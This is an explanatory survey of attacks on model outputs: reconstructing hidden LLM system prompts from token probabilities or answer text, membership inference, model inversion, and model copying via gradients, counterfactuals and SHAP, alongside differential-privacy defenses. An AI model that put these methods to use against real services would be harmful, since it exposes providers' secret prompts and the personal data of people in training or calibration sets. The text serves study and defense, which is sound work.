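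Developers may want log-probabilities, for example, to flag answers that are likely to be wrong or to test whether a text was in the training data. To get them from OpenAI, they must therefore use a weaker model or switch reasoning off. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through an OpenAI-compatible interface. The report is too old to show what current Gemini models return.

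### Recovering hidden prompts

Many products put instructions, known as a system prompt or system message, before the user's input. These instructions may contain business secrets, and the user's own prompt may contain personal data. Inferring either prompt from the model's outputs is a form of model inversion.

Token probabilities can reveal a hidden prompt because they depend on all of the preceding text. Suppose a hidden prompt tells a model to discuss only rail travel. Its next word might be "The", which reveals nothing about the prompt, but "train", "ticket" and "platform" will all be a little more likely than usual. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and Zhao (2023) trained a second language model on prompts paired with the probabilities they produced. This model then reconstructed unknown prompts from the probabilities for a single next token.

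Morris and Zhao report that they could often reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's token probabilities. Safety training hinders this less than it hinders attempts to get the model to repeat its instructions, presumably because a model that refuses still returns probabilities that depend on the prompt. Even when an API returned only text, they could recover enough of the probabilities to reconstruct the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues explain that this recovery method uses logit bias and takes about 800,000 queries to obtain one full set of token probabilities from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo.

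Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) improved on this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* by using the probabilities from several steps of the model's answer, since some clues to a prompt appear only later in the answer. Several lists of 100,000 probabilities are too much for the second model to take in. But by the rank argument, each list depends on only h numbers, so a linear formula can compress it to about that length without losing anything, just as two logits are enough to describe all four in the toy model. They report strong results on system messages, which are harder to recover than ordinary prompts, and conclude that next-token probabilities are considerably more vulnerable than researchers had thought.

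Even a short list of top tokens can leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes small classifiers trained on a model's top 20 logits, the number that OpenAI's API can return as log-probabilities. The classifiers predicted many features of the input that the model had not been asked about, and as few as 100 training examples were enough to beat chance. This reveals much less than reconstructing a prompt word for word, but it doesn't require logit bias.

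Withholding log-probabilities does not make prompts safe, because the answer itself depends on the prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers two attackers who see only text. One controls the last computer in a chain of machines that run a model jointly, and sees a single answer to another person's prompt. The other is a customer who sends many queries to a service and uses the answers to work out its system prompt. *PTP* (2026) also starts from the text of the answer, and trains a model to write backwards from the end of the answer to the beginning of the prompt.

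## How do scores and prediction sets reveal who was in the training data?

Training adjusts a model until it does well on its training records. The model usually ends up more confident about the right answer for those records than it would be if it hadn't been trained on them, and membership inference attacks test for this extra confidence.

The effect is strongest for unusual records. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, compared an image classifier's loss on its training pictures with its loss on new ones. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Most pictures in both groups had a low loss, but nearly all the high losses came from new pictures. The training set presumably contained just as many difficult pictures, so training must have lowered their losses.

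The simple attack described earlier labels a record a member if its score is high enough. It is bad at picking out members because a high score can mean either that the model memorised a difficult picture or that the picture was easy to begin with.

### Shadow models

To tell these cases apart, an attacker needs to know how the model treats records it has and hasn't seen. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, learned this from imitations of the target, called shadow models:

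1. Collect data similar to the target's training data and train several shadow models on parts of it.
2. Send each shadow model some of its own training records and some new ones. Store the full list of probabilities for each, marked "in" or "out".
3. Train a second classifier to tell the "in" lists from the "out" lists.
4. Query the target with the record of interest and run the second classifier on the answer.

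The second classifier learns what answers to training records generally look like. It doesn't account for how difficult each record is, so it can mistake an easy picture that wasn't in the training data for one that was.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues solved this problem by testing one record at a time. Their attacker knows the record's true class and can train models of the same design as the target on similar data. The attack has five steps:

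1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record in their training data and half without it.
2. Query each one with the record, note the confidence p in the true class, and convert it to a logit, ln(p/(1−p)). The logits roughly follow a bell curve, which raw probabilities don't.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the "in" logits and another to the "out" logits.
4. Query the target with the record and convert its answer in the same way.
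5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that logit by the height of the "out" curve. If this likelihood ratio is above a chosen threshold, label the record a member.

Suppose that, for one photo, the "in" logits have a mean of 4 and the "out" logits a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target returns a confidence of 0.99, which is a logit of 4.6. That is 0.6 from the "in" mean and 2.6 from the "out" mean:

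likelihood ratio = exp(−0.6²/2) / exp(−2.6²/2) = exp(3.2) ≈ 24

The answer is about 24 times as likely if the photo was in the training data. Other answers for the same photo would give very different results:

| Returned confidence | Logit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 5 to 1 against membership |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | About even |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 24 to 1 for membership |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | About 2,500 to 1 for membership |

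For an easier photo, the same 0.99 could count slightly against membership. If the means were 6 for "in" models and 5.8 for "out" models, the ratio would be about 0.77, because both kinds of model would normally give the photo a confidence above 0.99.

The probability of membership depends on both the ratio and how likely membership was to begin with. A ratio of 24 to 1 means a probability of 96% if half of the candidate photos were in the training data, but about 20% if only 1 in 100 were.

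An attacker who can accept wrongly flagging at most 1 in 1,000 non-members needs a stricter threshold. If every record had the same two curves as the first photo, that threshold would be a logit of 5.09, or a confidence of 0.994. The attack would then find 14% of members and miss the photo that scored 0.99. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would find 37% of members, including that photo.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% in Carlini, Chien and colleagues' own tests, the attack found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. They report that it was about ten times better than earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

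The attack's main drawback is that it requires training tens to hundreds of shadow models, each of which takes as much computation as the target. Dodd and colleagues used 64 for each of their image classifiers. They also found a way for developers, who know which records they trained on, to estimate the danger with little computation. The developer sets a loss cutoff that only 1 in 1,000 training records exceeds, then measures the share of new records above it. Across ten image model designs and four data sets, this share predicted the attack's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. Predictions based on the gap between training and test accuracy, a more familiar warning sign, had a typical error of 8.6 points.

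### Calibration and uncertainty

Overconfidence makes the attack easier, but two models that are equally overconfident can leak very different amounts. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, simulated an attack on a ten-class model and varied three properties one at a time:

- Calibration error is the gap between the model's average confidence in a training record's label and the true probability of that label, divided by the true probability. The attack improves as this error grows.
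- Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data itself, as when the same symptoms can come from two diseases. The attack gets worse as it grows.
- Epistemic uncertainty comes from having limited data, and appears as disagreement between models trained on different samples. The attack again gets worse as it grows, because the attacker is less sure how the target would behave in either case.

In their standard setting, the label's true probability is 0.5. Models give the label an average confidence of 0.5 when trained without the record and 0.6 when trained with it, a calibration error of 0.2. But the confidence varies between models with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a single answer of 0.6 is weak evidence that the model trained on the record.

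These results depend on the assumption that the models' probabilities follow Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities. Zhu and colleagues checked this assumption on two image classifiers, for pictures of one class, and found a close fit. The attack results all come from simulations.

Better calibration may therefore protect training data less than it seems. Developers normally check calibration on new data, but the models in these simulations are overconfident on training records. In the standard setting, average confidence is exactly right for records the model hasn't seen. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, also does little against an attacker who sees every probability and can rescale the shadow models the same way.

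Small training sets may still be unsafe despite the result for epistemic uncertainty, because they can also make a model more overconfident, and the simulation held overconfidence fixed. The simulation also assumed that models disagree equally about a record whether or not they trained on it. Dodd and colleagues found that for image classifiers, training on a record often reduces this disagreement a lot. For the first photo, halving the standard deviation of the "in" logits would raise the likelihood ratio for an answer of exactly 4 from about 7 to 15. So the most exposed records are those that models disagree about until they train on them.

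### Membership tests for language models

Language models are harder to attack this way. The usual score for a text is its average log-probability per token, and most tokens give no indication of whether the text was in the training data. Large text collections also contain many near-copies, so adding or removing one document may hardly change the model.

Dodd and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 524,000 texts from a public web collection. The losses on training texts and new texts had almost the same distribution. Training on a text also reduced disagreement between models much less than training on an image did. The attacker therefore had to rely on small shifts in the average score, and could estimate them only by training 127 other models.

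Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the likelihood-ratio attack on GPT-2 models of similar sizes. The attack beat guessing, but in realistic settings a random member scored higher than a random non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is far too weak to show that a particular document was in the training data, unless the attack gives much stronger evidence for that document than for most.

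Some of the better attack results came from flawed benchmarks. Researchers often don't know exactly what a commercial model trained on, so they may use old articles as members and articles written after training as non-members. An attack can then succeed by telling old articles from new ones, without using any information from the model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that most attacks barely beat guessing when members and non-members came from the same source. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that simple methods that never query the model beat the published attacks on several such flawed benchmarks.

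These failures don't prove that the models are safe, because a stronger attack could always succeed where an earlier one failed (Cresswell, 2025, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*). Most of the evidence also comes from models trained on huge, general datasets. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on a few thousand patient notes, there are fewer near-copies, so its patients may be easier to identify.

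### What do prediction sets leak?

In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the attack did best when the service returned the full list of probabilities, worse when it returned only the confidence in the true label, and worst when it returned a prediction set. The order was the same when the attacker could wrongly flag only 1 in 1,000 non-members. Their formulas suggest that the attacker's advantage from seeing the full list instead of only the true label's confidence grows with the number of classes.

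A prediction set is a list of candidate answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The usual way to build one is split conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set of labelled records that the model did not train on. Suppose the developer of the husky classifier has 99 calibration pictures:

1. For each picture, subtract the model's probability for the true class from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
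2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose this is 0.8.
3. For a new picture, include every class whose probability is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

For the earlier photo, with scores of 0.67 for husky, 0.24 for wolf and 0.09 for fox, the model returns the set {husky, wolf}. A less certain model returns longer sets. If the photo had been in the training data, the model might have given husky 0.85 and returned {husky} alone, but it would return {husky} for many new photos too.

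How much a prediction set leaks depends on its probability cutoff. In the likelihood-ratio example, with means of 4 and 2, a cutoff of 0.2 would include the photo's true class in the set for practically every model, so finding it there would not help reveal membership. With a cutoff of 0.95, the set would include the true class for 85% of "in" models and 17% of "out" models. Finding it there would favour membership by about 5 to 1, compared with 24 to 1 for the exact score of 0.99.

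Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern. A very low probability threshold puts every class in the prediction set and a very high one leaves it empty, so neither helps the attacker. The most revealing threshold in their simulation was 0.6. They also tried adding randomness to which classes the service includes. Enough randomness defeats the attack completely, but each class then has a 50% chance of appearing regardless of the picture.

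### The people in the calibration set

Prediction sets also create a risk for people whose records were used for calibration but not for training. In the husky example, the cutoff of 0.8 comes from one calibration picture, and removing a picture can move the cutoff to a neighbouring value. Someone who sees both the probabilities and the sets can estimate the cutoff. If they also know most of the calibration records, they may be able to test whether a certain person's record is in the calibration set.

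Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Private Prediction Sets*, point out that training the model with differential privacy does not protect the people in the calibration data, because their data is used only after training. They do not demonstrate an attack that exploits this gap in the guarantee. A hospital's calibration records, though, could be just as sensitive as its training records.

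They close the gap by making the choice of cutoff differentially private as well. A method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record never makes any output more than e^ε times as likely. This limits the likelihood ratio an attacker can get from the output. An ε of 0.1 caps the ratio at about 1.1, an ε of 1 at about 2.7, and an ε of 8 at almost 3,000. A ratio of 24 would be impossible with an ε below about 3.2.

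Their method changes how the developer picks the cutoff:

1. Round the calibration results into bins, whose edges are the possible cutoffs.
2. Give each possible cutoff a penalty that grows with its distance from the target position in the sorted list.
3. Pick a cutoff at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the penalty rises. A smaller ε makes the choice more random.
4. Aim a little higher than the 90% position, so that the sets still contain the true answer at least 90% of the time despite the randomness.

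### What does privacy cost in set size?

With plenty of calibration data, a private cutoff barely enlarges the prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 calibration images and an ε of 8, and the sets grew very slightly. On ImageNet, with 30,000 calibration images, set sizes hardly changed over a range of privacy levels.

Private training had greater drawbacks. It limits how much each record can influence a model update and then adds noise. This method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 67%, and the less accurate model needed larger prediction sets to reach 90% coverage. Cresswell explains that the limit shrinks the largest corrections, which often come from small groups that the model handles badly. These groups can then lose the most accuracy, and less accurate predictions tend to require larger sets.

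One experiment used 1,000 chest X-rays to calibrate a model that diagnosed viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia or neither. The model was only 75% accurate, but the median share of prediction sets that contained the right diagnosis was 90.4%. However, the model was trained without differential privacy, so the method protected only the patients in the calibration set.

With little data or a strict ε, private prediction sets can become useless. For example, with 1,000 calibration records, an ε of 0.1 and 100 bins, the formula for the target quantile gives a value above 100%. The target then becomes the highest possible cutoff, so the sets may include almost every answer.

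In *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a smaller correction to the target position, 2/(nε), where n is the number of calibration records, so in the same case they aim for 92%. They also use all of the data for both training and calibration instead of splitting it. This would normally make the prediction sets too small, because a model is too confident about records it trained on. But private training limits the effect of any one record, which reduces the difference in confidence between training records and new ones. Membership attacks exploit that same difference.

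They tested the method mostly on models that predict a number and return a range. At an ε of 0.1, the 2021 method for picking a cutoff almost always chose the highest value on the smaller data sets, which made its ranges nearly meaningless. Their ranges were shorter and came closer to the 90% target, and they were also shorter on a larger data set of 52,416 power consumption records.

The shorter ranges come with a weaker guarantee. The 2021 method reaches 90% for any distribution of data, as long as the calibration records and the new ones come from the same source. Wu and colleagues prove the same level only by also assuming that the random choice doesn't lean towards cutoffs that are too low, and that every possible cutoff works about as well on new records as on old ones. They say future work could look for conditions that are easier to check.

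### Reconstructing records from confidence scores

In the loan model, model inversion can take one line of arithmetic. Suppose someone knows that an applicant has an income of 0.5 and years in job of 0.3, and sees the returned approval probability of 0.40. The logit is −0.4, so:

2 × 0.5 − 3 × debt + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.4

The debt must be 0.4. If the bank had returned only "refused", the attacker would know only that the debt was above about 0.27. Private training would not stop the attacker from working out the debt, because the applicant's record need not be in the training data.

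In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used confidence scores to infer hidden answers in lifestyle surveys, including whether a person had admitted to cheating on their partner. An attacker can try each possible answer and favour those that fit the model's output and are common in the population.

They also reconstructed faces from a face recognition model, starting with only a person's name. The attacker begins with a blank or average image and changes it step by step to raise the model's confidence in that name. Tramèr and colleagues later ran this attack on their copied model. The attack reveals a person's appearance because each class is one person. The same search on the husky classifier would produce something like a generic husky, without exposing any single training picture.

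More recent work recovers individual training records, but from a model's parameters instead of its scores. Cherubin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security*, attacked logistic regressions that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from five features, such as age and weekly working hours. The attacker knew every training record except one. To learn how the missing record affects the parameters, the attacker trained 100,000 models, each with a different record in its place.

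Compared with guessing the median, the attack reduced the error for age by 67%, for education by 53% and for working hours by 30%. It also used conformal prediction to give a range for each value. The ranges for age were about 15 years wide on average, and 91% of them contained the true age.

Returned probabilities could be enough to start this attack, since an attacker can calculate all the parameters of a logistic regression with five features from six exact probabilities. But a single record barely changes the parameters, so the probabilities would have to be very precise. The attacker must also know all the other records, a demanding requirement that Cherubin uses to study the worst case. The attack did no better than guessing the median when the target model was trained with differential privacy at an ε of 5.

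## How do explanations help an outsider copy a model?

The competitor in the earlier example copied the bank's loan model with four exact probabilities. If the bank also explains its decisions, one or two queries are enough. For larger models, an explanation can save an attacker thousands of queries or almost none, depending on what it contains and what the service already returns.

### Copying the loan model from an explanation

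One saliency query returns the loan model's three weights, (2, −3, 1), and one probability gives the intercept. The refused applicant's probability of 0.40 corresponds to a logit of −0.4. The features contribute 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the intercept is −0.5.

Some services may return the gradient of the probability instead, which is p(1 − p) times the weights. For this applicant, p(1 − p) is 0.24 and the gradient is (0.48, −0.72, 0.24), so the competitor divides by 0.24 and gets the weights again. A saliency map without signs would show 2, 3 and 1. The competitor would have to guess the signs, but it is easy to guess that debt counts against an applicant.

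A SHAP value for a linear model is weight × (value − average), so a single explanation mixes the weights with averages that the competitor may not know. A second query removes the averages:

| Feature | SHAP, refused applicant | SHAP, all-zero input | Difference | Difference in input | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.2 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 0.4 | −3 |
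| Years in job | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

A counterfactual reveals the boundary between approval and refusal. The all-zero input has z = −0.5, so the bank refuses it. If "nearest" means the shortest straight line, the path to the boundary runs parallel to the weights and ends at (0.071, −0.107, 0.036). (A debt below zero makes no sense for a person, but an API may accept it.) The three changes are in the ratio 2 : −3 : 1, and the boundary must pass through the new point, so the competitor can now predict every decision the bank will make. To predict the probabilities as well, it needs one returned probability, because the doubled copy of the loan model would give the same counterfactual.

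This depends on how the bank measures distance. If it adds up the changes to each feature, the smallest change is to lower debt alone, by 0.167, because debt has the largest weight. The competitor then learns which feature matters most and one point on the boundary, but needs three such points, from different starting inputs, to determine the whole boundary.

Some tools also go slightly past the boundary, stopping only when the new input reaches a set probability such as 0.6. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, get around this by sending the counterfactual back and asking for a counterfactual to it. The two points lie equally far from the boundary on opposite sides, so their midpoint is on it. They prove that one such pair is enough to copy every decision of a two-class linear model.

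Having the gradient saves only three queries when copying a model with three features, but it saves more as the number of features grows. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) calculate that copying a one-layer model that classifies 784-pixel pictures takes one query with the gradient and 784 without it.

### Gradients of neural networks

A neural network's gradient changes from one input to another. In a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, it stays the same within a region and jumps at each kink, where a unit switches on or off. Milli and colleagues use these jumps to recover the network:

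1. Pick a random line through the space of inputs. Compare gradients along it, repeatedly halving the gap, until two points that are very close together have different gradients.
2. Subtract one gradient from the other. Each gradient is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on, so the difference is the contribution of the unit that switched.
3. Continue along the line until every unit has turned up.
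4. The subtraction leaves open which side of the kink the unit is on for. Use the network's ordinary outputs at a further set of inputs to settle this by solving linear equations.

Suppose a network returns 2 × max(income, 0) − 3 × max(debt, 0). Its gradient is (2, −3) when both features are positive and (2, 0) when only income is positive. The difference, (0, −3), is the debt unit's contribution to the gradient.

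"Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations" proves that an attacker who receives gradients as explanations can copy a network with h hidden units using a number of queries that grows roughly as h log h, however many features the inputs have. Without gradients, each query returns only one number, so the attacker needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A network with 784 features and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. The proof requires exact gradients and hidden units whose weights are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than features.

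For deeper networks they had no such proof, so they trained copies to match both the original's outputs and its gradients. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on outputs alone needed 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the same design needed 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 output queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed for 75% accuracy by only a factor of 10. Gradients hardly helped when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

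Part of the saving comes from getting more numbers per query. An MNIST gradient has 784 numbers for each class it explains, while the plain output has ten in total. The saving was practically the same when the raw gradient was replaced with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an input to make a clearer saliency map.

Gradients can also partly make up for a lack of data. When Milli and colleagues sent random noise to the MNIST network instead of digits, 10 gradient queries gave a copy with 84% accuracy. With outputs alone, 10,000 queries gave a copy with only 71% accuracy.

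*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) presents an attack for this situation. The attacker trains a second network, a generator, to produce pictures on which the copy and the original disagree, then trains the copy on those pictures. To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the disagreement would change with each of a picture's 3,072 pixel values. Earlier attacks estimated this by making small random changes to the picture and querying the original again. An attacker who receives the original's gradient can calculate it exactly.

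In the standard setting this removes only one query in seven, so most of the benefit must come from replacing a rough estimate with the exact direction. On CIFAR-10, where the original was 95.5% accurate, the copies did as follows:

| Queries | Copy with gradients | Copy without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

The right-hand column probably overstates how useful gradients are. It comes from Miura and colleagues' rerun of an older attack, whose inventors had reported 88.1% accuracy at 20 million queries. Even compared with that result, gradients cut the queries by at least half. Oksuz and colleagues report a larger saving, with 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million to reach 81.13% accuracy. Those numbers are not in the 2021 paper and presumably come from a version published in 2024. They also rely on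 a rerun of the older attack. Miura and colleagues also restarted any run whose copy was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries, and a real attacker would have to make the queries in the failed run as well.

The gain did not appear in every test. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, both attacks reached 92.5% with 2 million queries. On CIFAR-10 with a different loss function, both stopped at about 72% because the gradients became too small to be useful.

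Two other facts limit the danger to image services. The attack needs signed gradients for all ten classes, or 30,720 numbers per picture, while a heat map made for people to view gives only one unsigned value per pixel. An attacker can also now make a good copy of a classifier of everyday photographs without any explanations, and with far fewer resources, by querying it with images from an image generator. Gradients should matter more for specialised data that an image generator can't imitate.

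### Training a copy on counterfactuals

When a model isn't linear, one counterfactual no longer determines the whole boundary, but it still gives the attacker a labelled example close to it. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used these examples as training data in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. Their attacker sent inputs to the service, received a decision and a counterfactual for each, and trained a network on both the inputs and the counterfactuals.

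They tested this on small neural networks trained on census, criminal-justice and credit data. With 1,000 queries, fidelity was about 94% or more on the census data, 93% on the criminal-justice data and 98% on the credit data. For the census model, they also varied what the attacker knew about the training data:

| Attacker's knowledge | Fidelity with 100 queries | Fidelity with 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
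| Has real records from the same source | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how common each value of each feature is | 86% | 93–94% |
| Knows only the possible range of values | 82% | 84–86% |

Knowing the design of the original network made almost no difference.

With few queries, the copy's boundary can be far from the real one. If the lender refuses a person with an income of £30,000 and gives £45,000 as the counterfactual, a copy trained on these two points will tend to put its boundary about halfway between them, at £37,500, although the real one is just under £45,000. DualCF corrects this with the same trick that worked for linear models. The attacker submits £45,000 and asks what would turn the approval into a refusal. If the answer is £44,900, the copy's boundary has to fall in the £100 gap between those two incomes.

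In Wang and colleagues' tests on two artificial and three real data sets, DualCF had the highest fidelity when queries were few, and its fidelity varied less between runs. Its advantage shrank with more queries, because many ordinary predictions are also enough to train a good copy. The method only works if the service explains approvals as well as refusals, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is uncommon. A lender that offers recourse only to people it has refused would block the extra step.

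### Why several different counterfactuals leak more

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, because one person may find it easier to earn more and another to pay off debt. The loan model shows what this costs. The refused applicant has z = −0.4, and the bank could offer three ways to reach zero, each of which changes a single feature:

| Option | Change needed | 0.4 ÷ change |
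|---|---|---|
| Raise income from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Lower debt from 0.4 to 0.267 | −0.133 | −3 |
| Raise years in job from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |

The competitor doesn't know the 0.4, but dividing any fixed number by each of the three changes gives the weights in the right proportions. The bank's one answer therefore reveals the whole boundary. If the bank had returned only the easiest single change, the competitor would have learned just one point on the boundary.

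When the decision boundary is curved, different counterfactuals for the same query land on different parts of it, so an outsider can copy its shape with fewer queries. Aïvodji and colleagues tested three, five and seven counterfactuals per query, and fidelity rose with the number. The tool they used, DiCE, scores a set of counterfactuals by how close they are to the original input and how much they differ from each other. Fidelity was generally higher when they gave more weight to both criteria.

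Diversity can even matter more than closeness. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) ran both of these attacks with DiCE's approximate counterfactuals and with the nearest possible ones. The approximate ones produced better copies in most of their experiments, so a company can't assume that rougher explanations are safer. They suggest that the approximate counterfactuals work better because they are more varied and don't all sit right at the boundary.

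### Exact copies of trees and forests

The nearest possible counterfactual becomes much more powerful when the attack makes use of the guarantee that nothing nearer exists. Khouna and colleagues built such an attack for decision trees:

1. Start with a box that contains every possible input. Query its centre and ask for the nearest counterfactual inside the box.
2. Note which feature changed and its new value, which is a threshold in the tree. In their example, two features run from 0 to 1, and the centre (0.5, 0.5) has the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). The tree must have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature.
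3. Cut the box in two at that threshold and repeat the process in each part.
4. If a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same label, and that box is finished.

When no unfinished boxes remain, the copy makes the same decision as the original for every possible input. On most data sets, reaching this point took orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' tree-path method, which needs an output that identifies the leaf. The gap was smaller for large trees on the data with the most features.

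The attack also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, because a forest's decisions can still be described by boxes. Khouna and colleagues tested forests on one data set, a criminal-justice set with only five features:

| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
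| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

These numbers are low because large forests are redundant, and a fairly simple tree can make the same decisions. With five features, there are also few ways to divide up the inputs. In the worst case, the number of queries is nearly twice the number of boxes the thresholds can form. Ten thresholds on each of five features could take about 322,000 queries, and ten on each of ten features about 52 billion. The low counts for this data set are therefore weak evidence about forests with dozens of features.

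The guarantee also requires a service that always finds the nearest counterfactual, lets the caller restrict the search to a chosen box, and reports correctly when there is none. Khouna and colleagues met these conditions by running an exact optimiser themselves. Many tools use faster, approximate searches. If such a search missed a counterfactual, the attack would give a whole box the wrong label, and if it returned one that wasn't the nearest, the attack could cut the box in the wrong place.

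### LIME and SHAP as guides to the next query

An attacker can also use an explanation to choose the next query. AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues, does this using only the label and a LIME or SHAP explanation. The explanation shows which features mattered most for an input. The attacker changes those features to explore the nearby decision boundary, then trains a copy on all the answers.

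The AUTOLYCUS paper reports that its attack produced close copies of several simple models of tabular data, including a logistic regression for breast cancer with 100 queries. Complex trees needed more queries and more varied starting data. For logistic regression, the attack isn't an obvious improvement on solving equations, and it helps mainly when the service returns labels without probabilities.

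AUTOLYCUS failed on images, where LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels didn't contain enough useful information. These scores can help an attacker copy a credit model because a feature such as debt has a meaning of its own, and changing it can reverse a decision. Changing one pixel almost never reverses a decision, so a list of important pixels is little help in choosing what to try next.

### How much does the explanation itself add?

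For an attack that uses explanations, marginal leakage can be written as a difference:

marginal leakage = M(output + explanation, K, Q) − M(output alone, K, Q)

M is a measure of success such as fidelity, K is the attacker's background knowledge, and Q is the number of queries. K and Q must be the same on both sides. Researchers can also fix the fidelity and compare the number of queries needed to reach it.

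How much an explanation helps depends on what the service already returns. If the bank gives exact probabilities, adding a gradient saves the competitor three queries out of four. If it gives only labels, the gradient replaces a much longer search. If it already gives both a gradient and a probability, a counterfactual adds nothing.

The extraction studies differ in how well they isolate this contribution:

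| Study | Same on both sides | Also different |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Source of inputs, network design, basic training method | Little else |
| Miura and colleagues | Network designs, most training settings | Older attack did worse than first reported |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Source of inputs, network designs | Number of queries, balance between classes |
| Wang and colleagues (DualCF) | Network design, training settings | Number of explanations per input |
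| Khouna and colleagues | Models under attack | Attack algorithm, outputs the attacker receives |

Some of the advantage that Aïvodji and colleagues found for counterfactuals may come from a weak baseline. Their attacker without explanations sent 8,059 queries to the census model and reached a fidelity of only 81%, less than the attacker with counterfactuals reached with 100 queries. The copy made without explanations had an accuracy of 76.06%, almost exactly what it would have scored by predicting a low income for everyone. Counterfactuals balance the two classes automatically, because each one has the opposite label to its input, but an attacker without them could have rebalanced the training data by other means.

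Khouna and colleagues' attack and the older attack on trees receive different outputs and process them differently, so comparing them can't show how much a counterfactual adds for an attacker who already has the scores. The comparison only shows which attack makes the exact copy more efficiently.

For image classifiers, Oksuz and colleagues point to an attack by Yan and others as a cleaner comparison. It trains a copy on predictions alone, then on predictions and feature attributions together. The attributions raised accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, but by 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. These gains are far less dramatic than the hundredfold savings from raw gradients on small networks.

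Even a careful comparison needs a definition of a query. The provider may run the model on thousands of altered copies of an input to produce one LIME explanation, while the customer sends a single request. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to say whether they count model runs or customer requests. If the service returns the same scores that LIME uses, an attacker can run LIME from outside, so the provider's explanation saves the attacker those queries but reveals nothing else.

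## How do explanations expose personal data?

Explanations can expose people whose records were used to train the model, mainly through membership inference. They can also expose the people whose cases they explain. For example, someone who gets hold of the explanation for a bank's refusal may be able to work out the applicant's income and debt, even if the model was never trained on that applicant's record.

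### Why gradients differ for training records

A model's extra confidence about its training records means that they tend to lie farther from the decision boundary. Far from the boundary, a small change to a feature hardly affects the probability, so the gradient is small. In the loan model, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the weights:

| Approval probability | Gradient | Variance of the three numbers |
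|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | (0.48, −0.72, 0.24) | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | (0.18, −0.27, 0.09) | 0.038 |
| 0.99 | (0.020, −0.030, 0.010) | 0.0005 |

Shokri, Strobel and Zick turned this into an attack in 2021. It calculates the variance of the numbers in an explanation and labels the record a member if the variance is below a threshold. Oksuz and colleagues report that a classifier trained on the whole explanation did slightly better than using the variance alone. Raw gradients generally leaked more than integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Leakage also depended on the number of features and classes and on how much the model overfitted.

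In the loan model, the variance depends only on the probability, so the gradient adds nothing to this test if the bank already returns exact probabilities. A neural network's gradient also varies from input to input, so it may contain membership information that the score doesn't.

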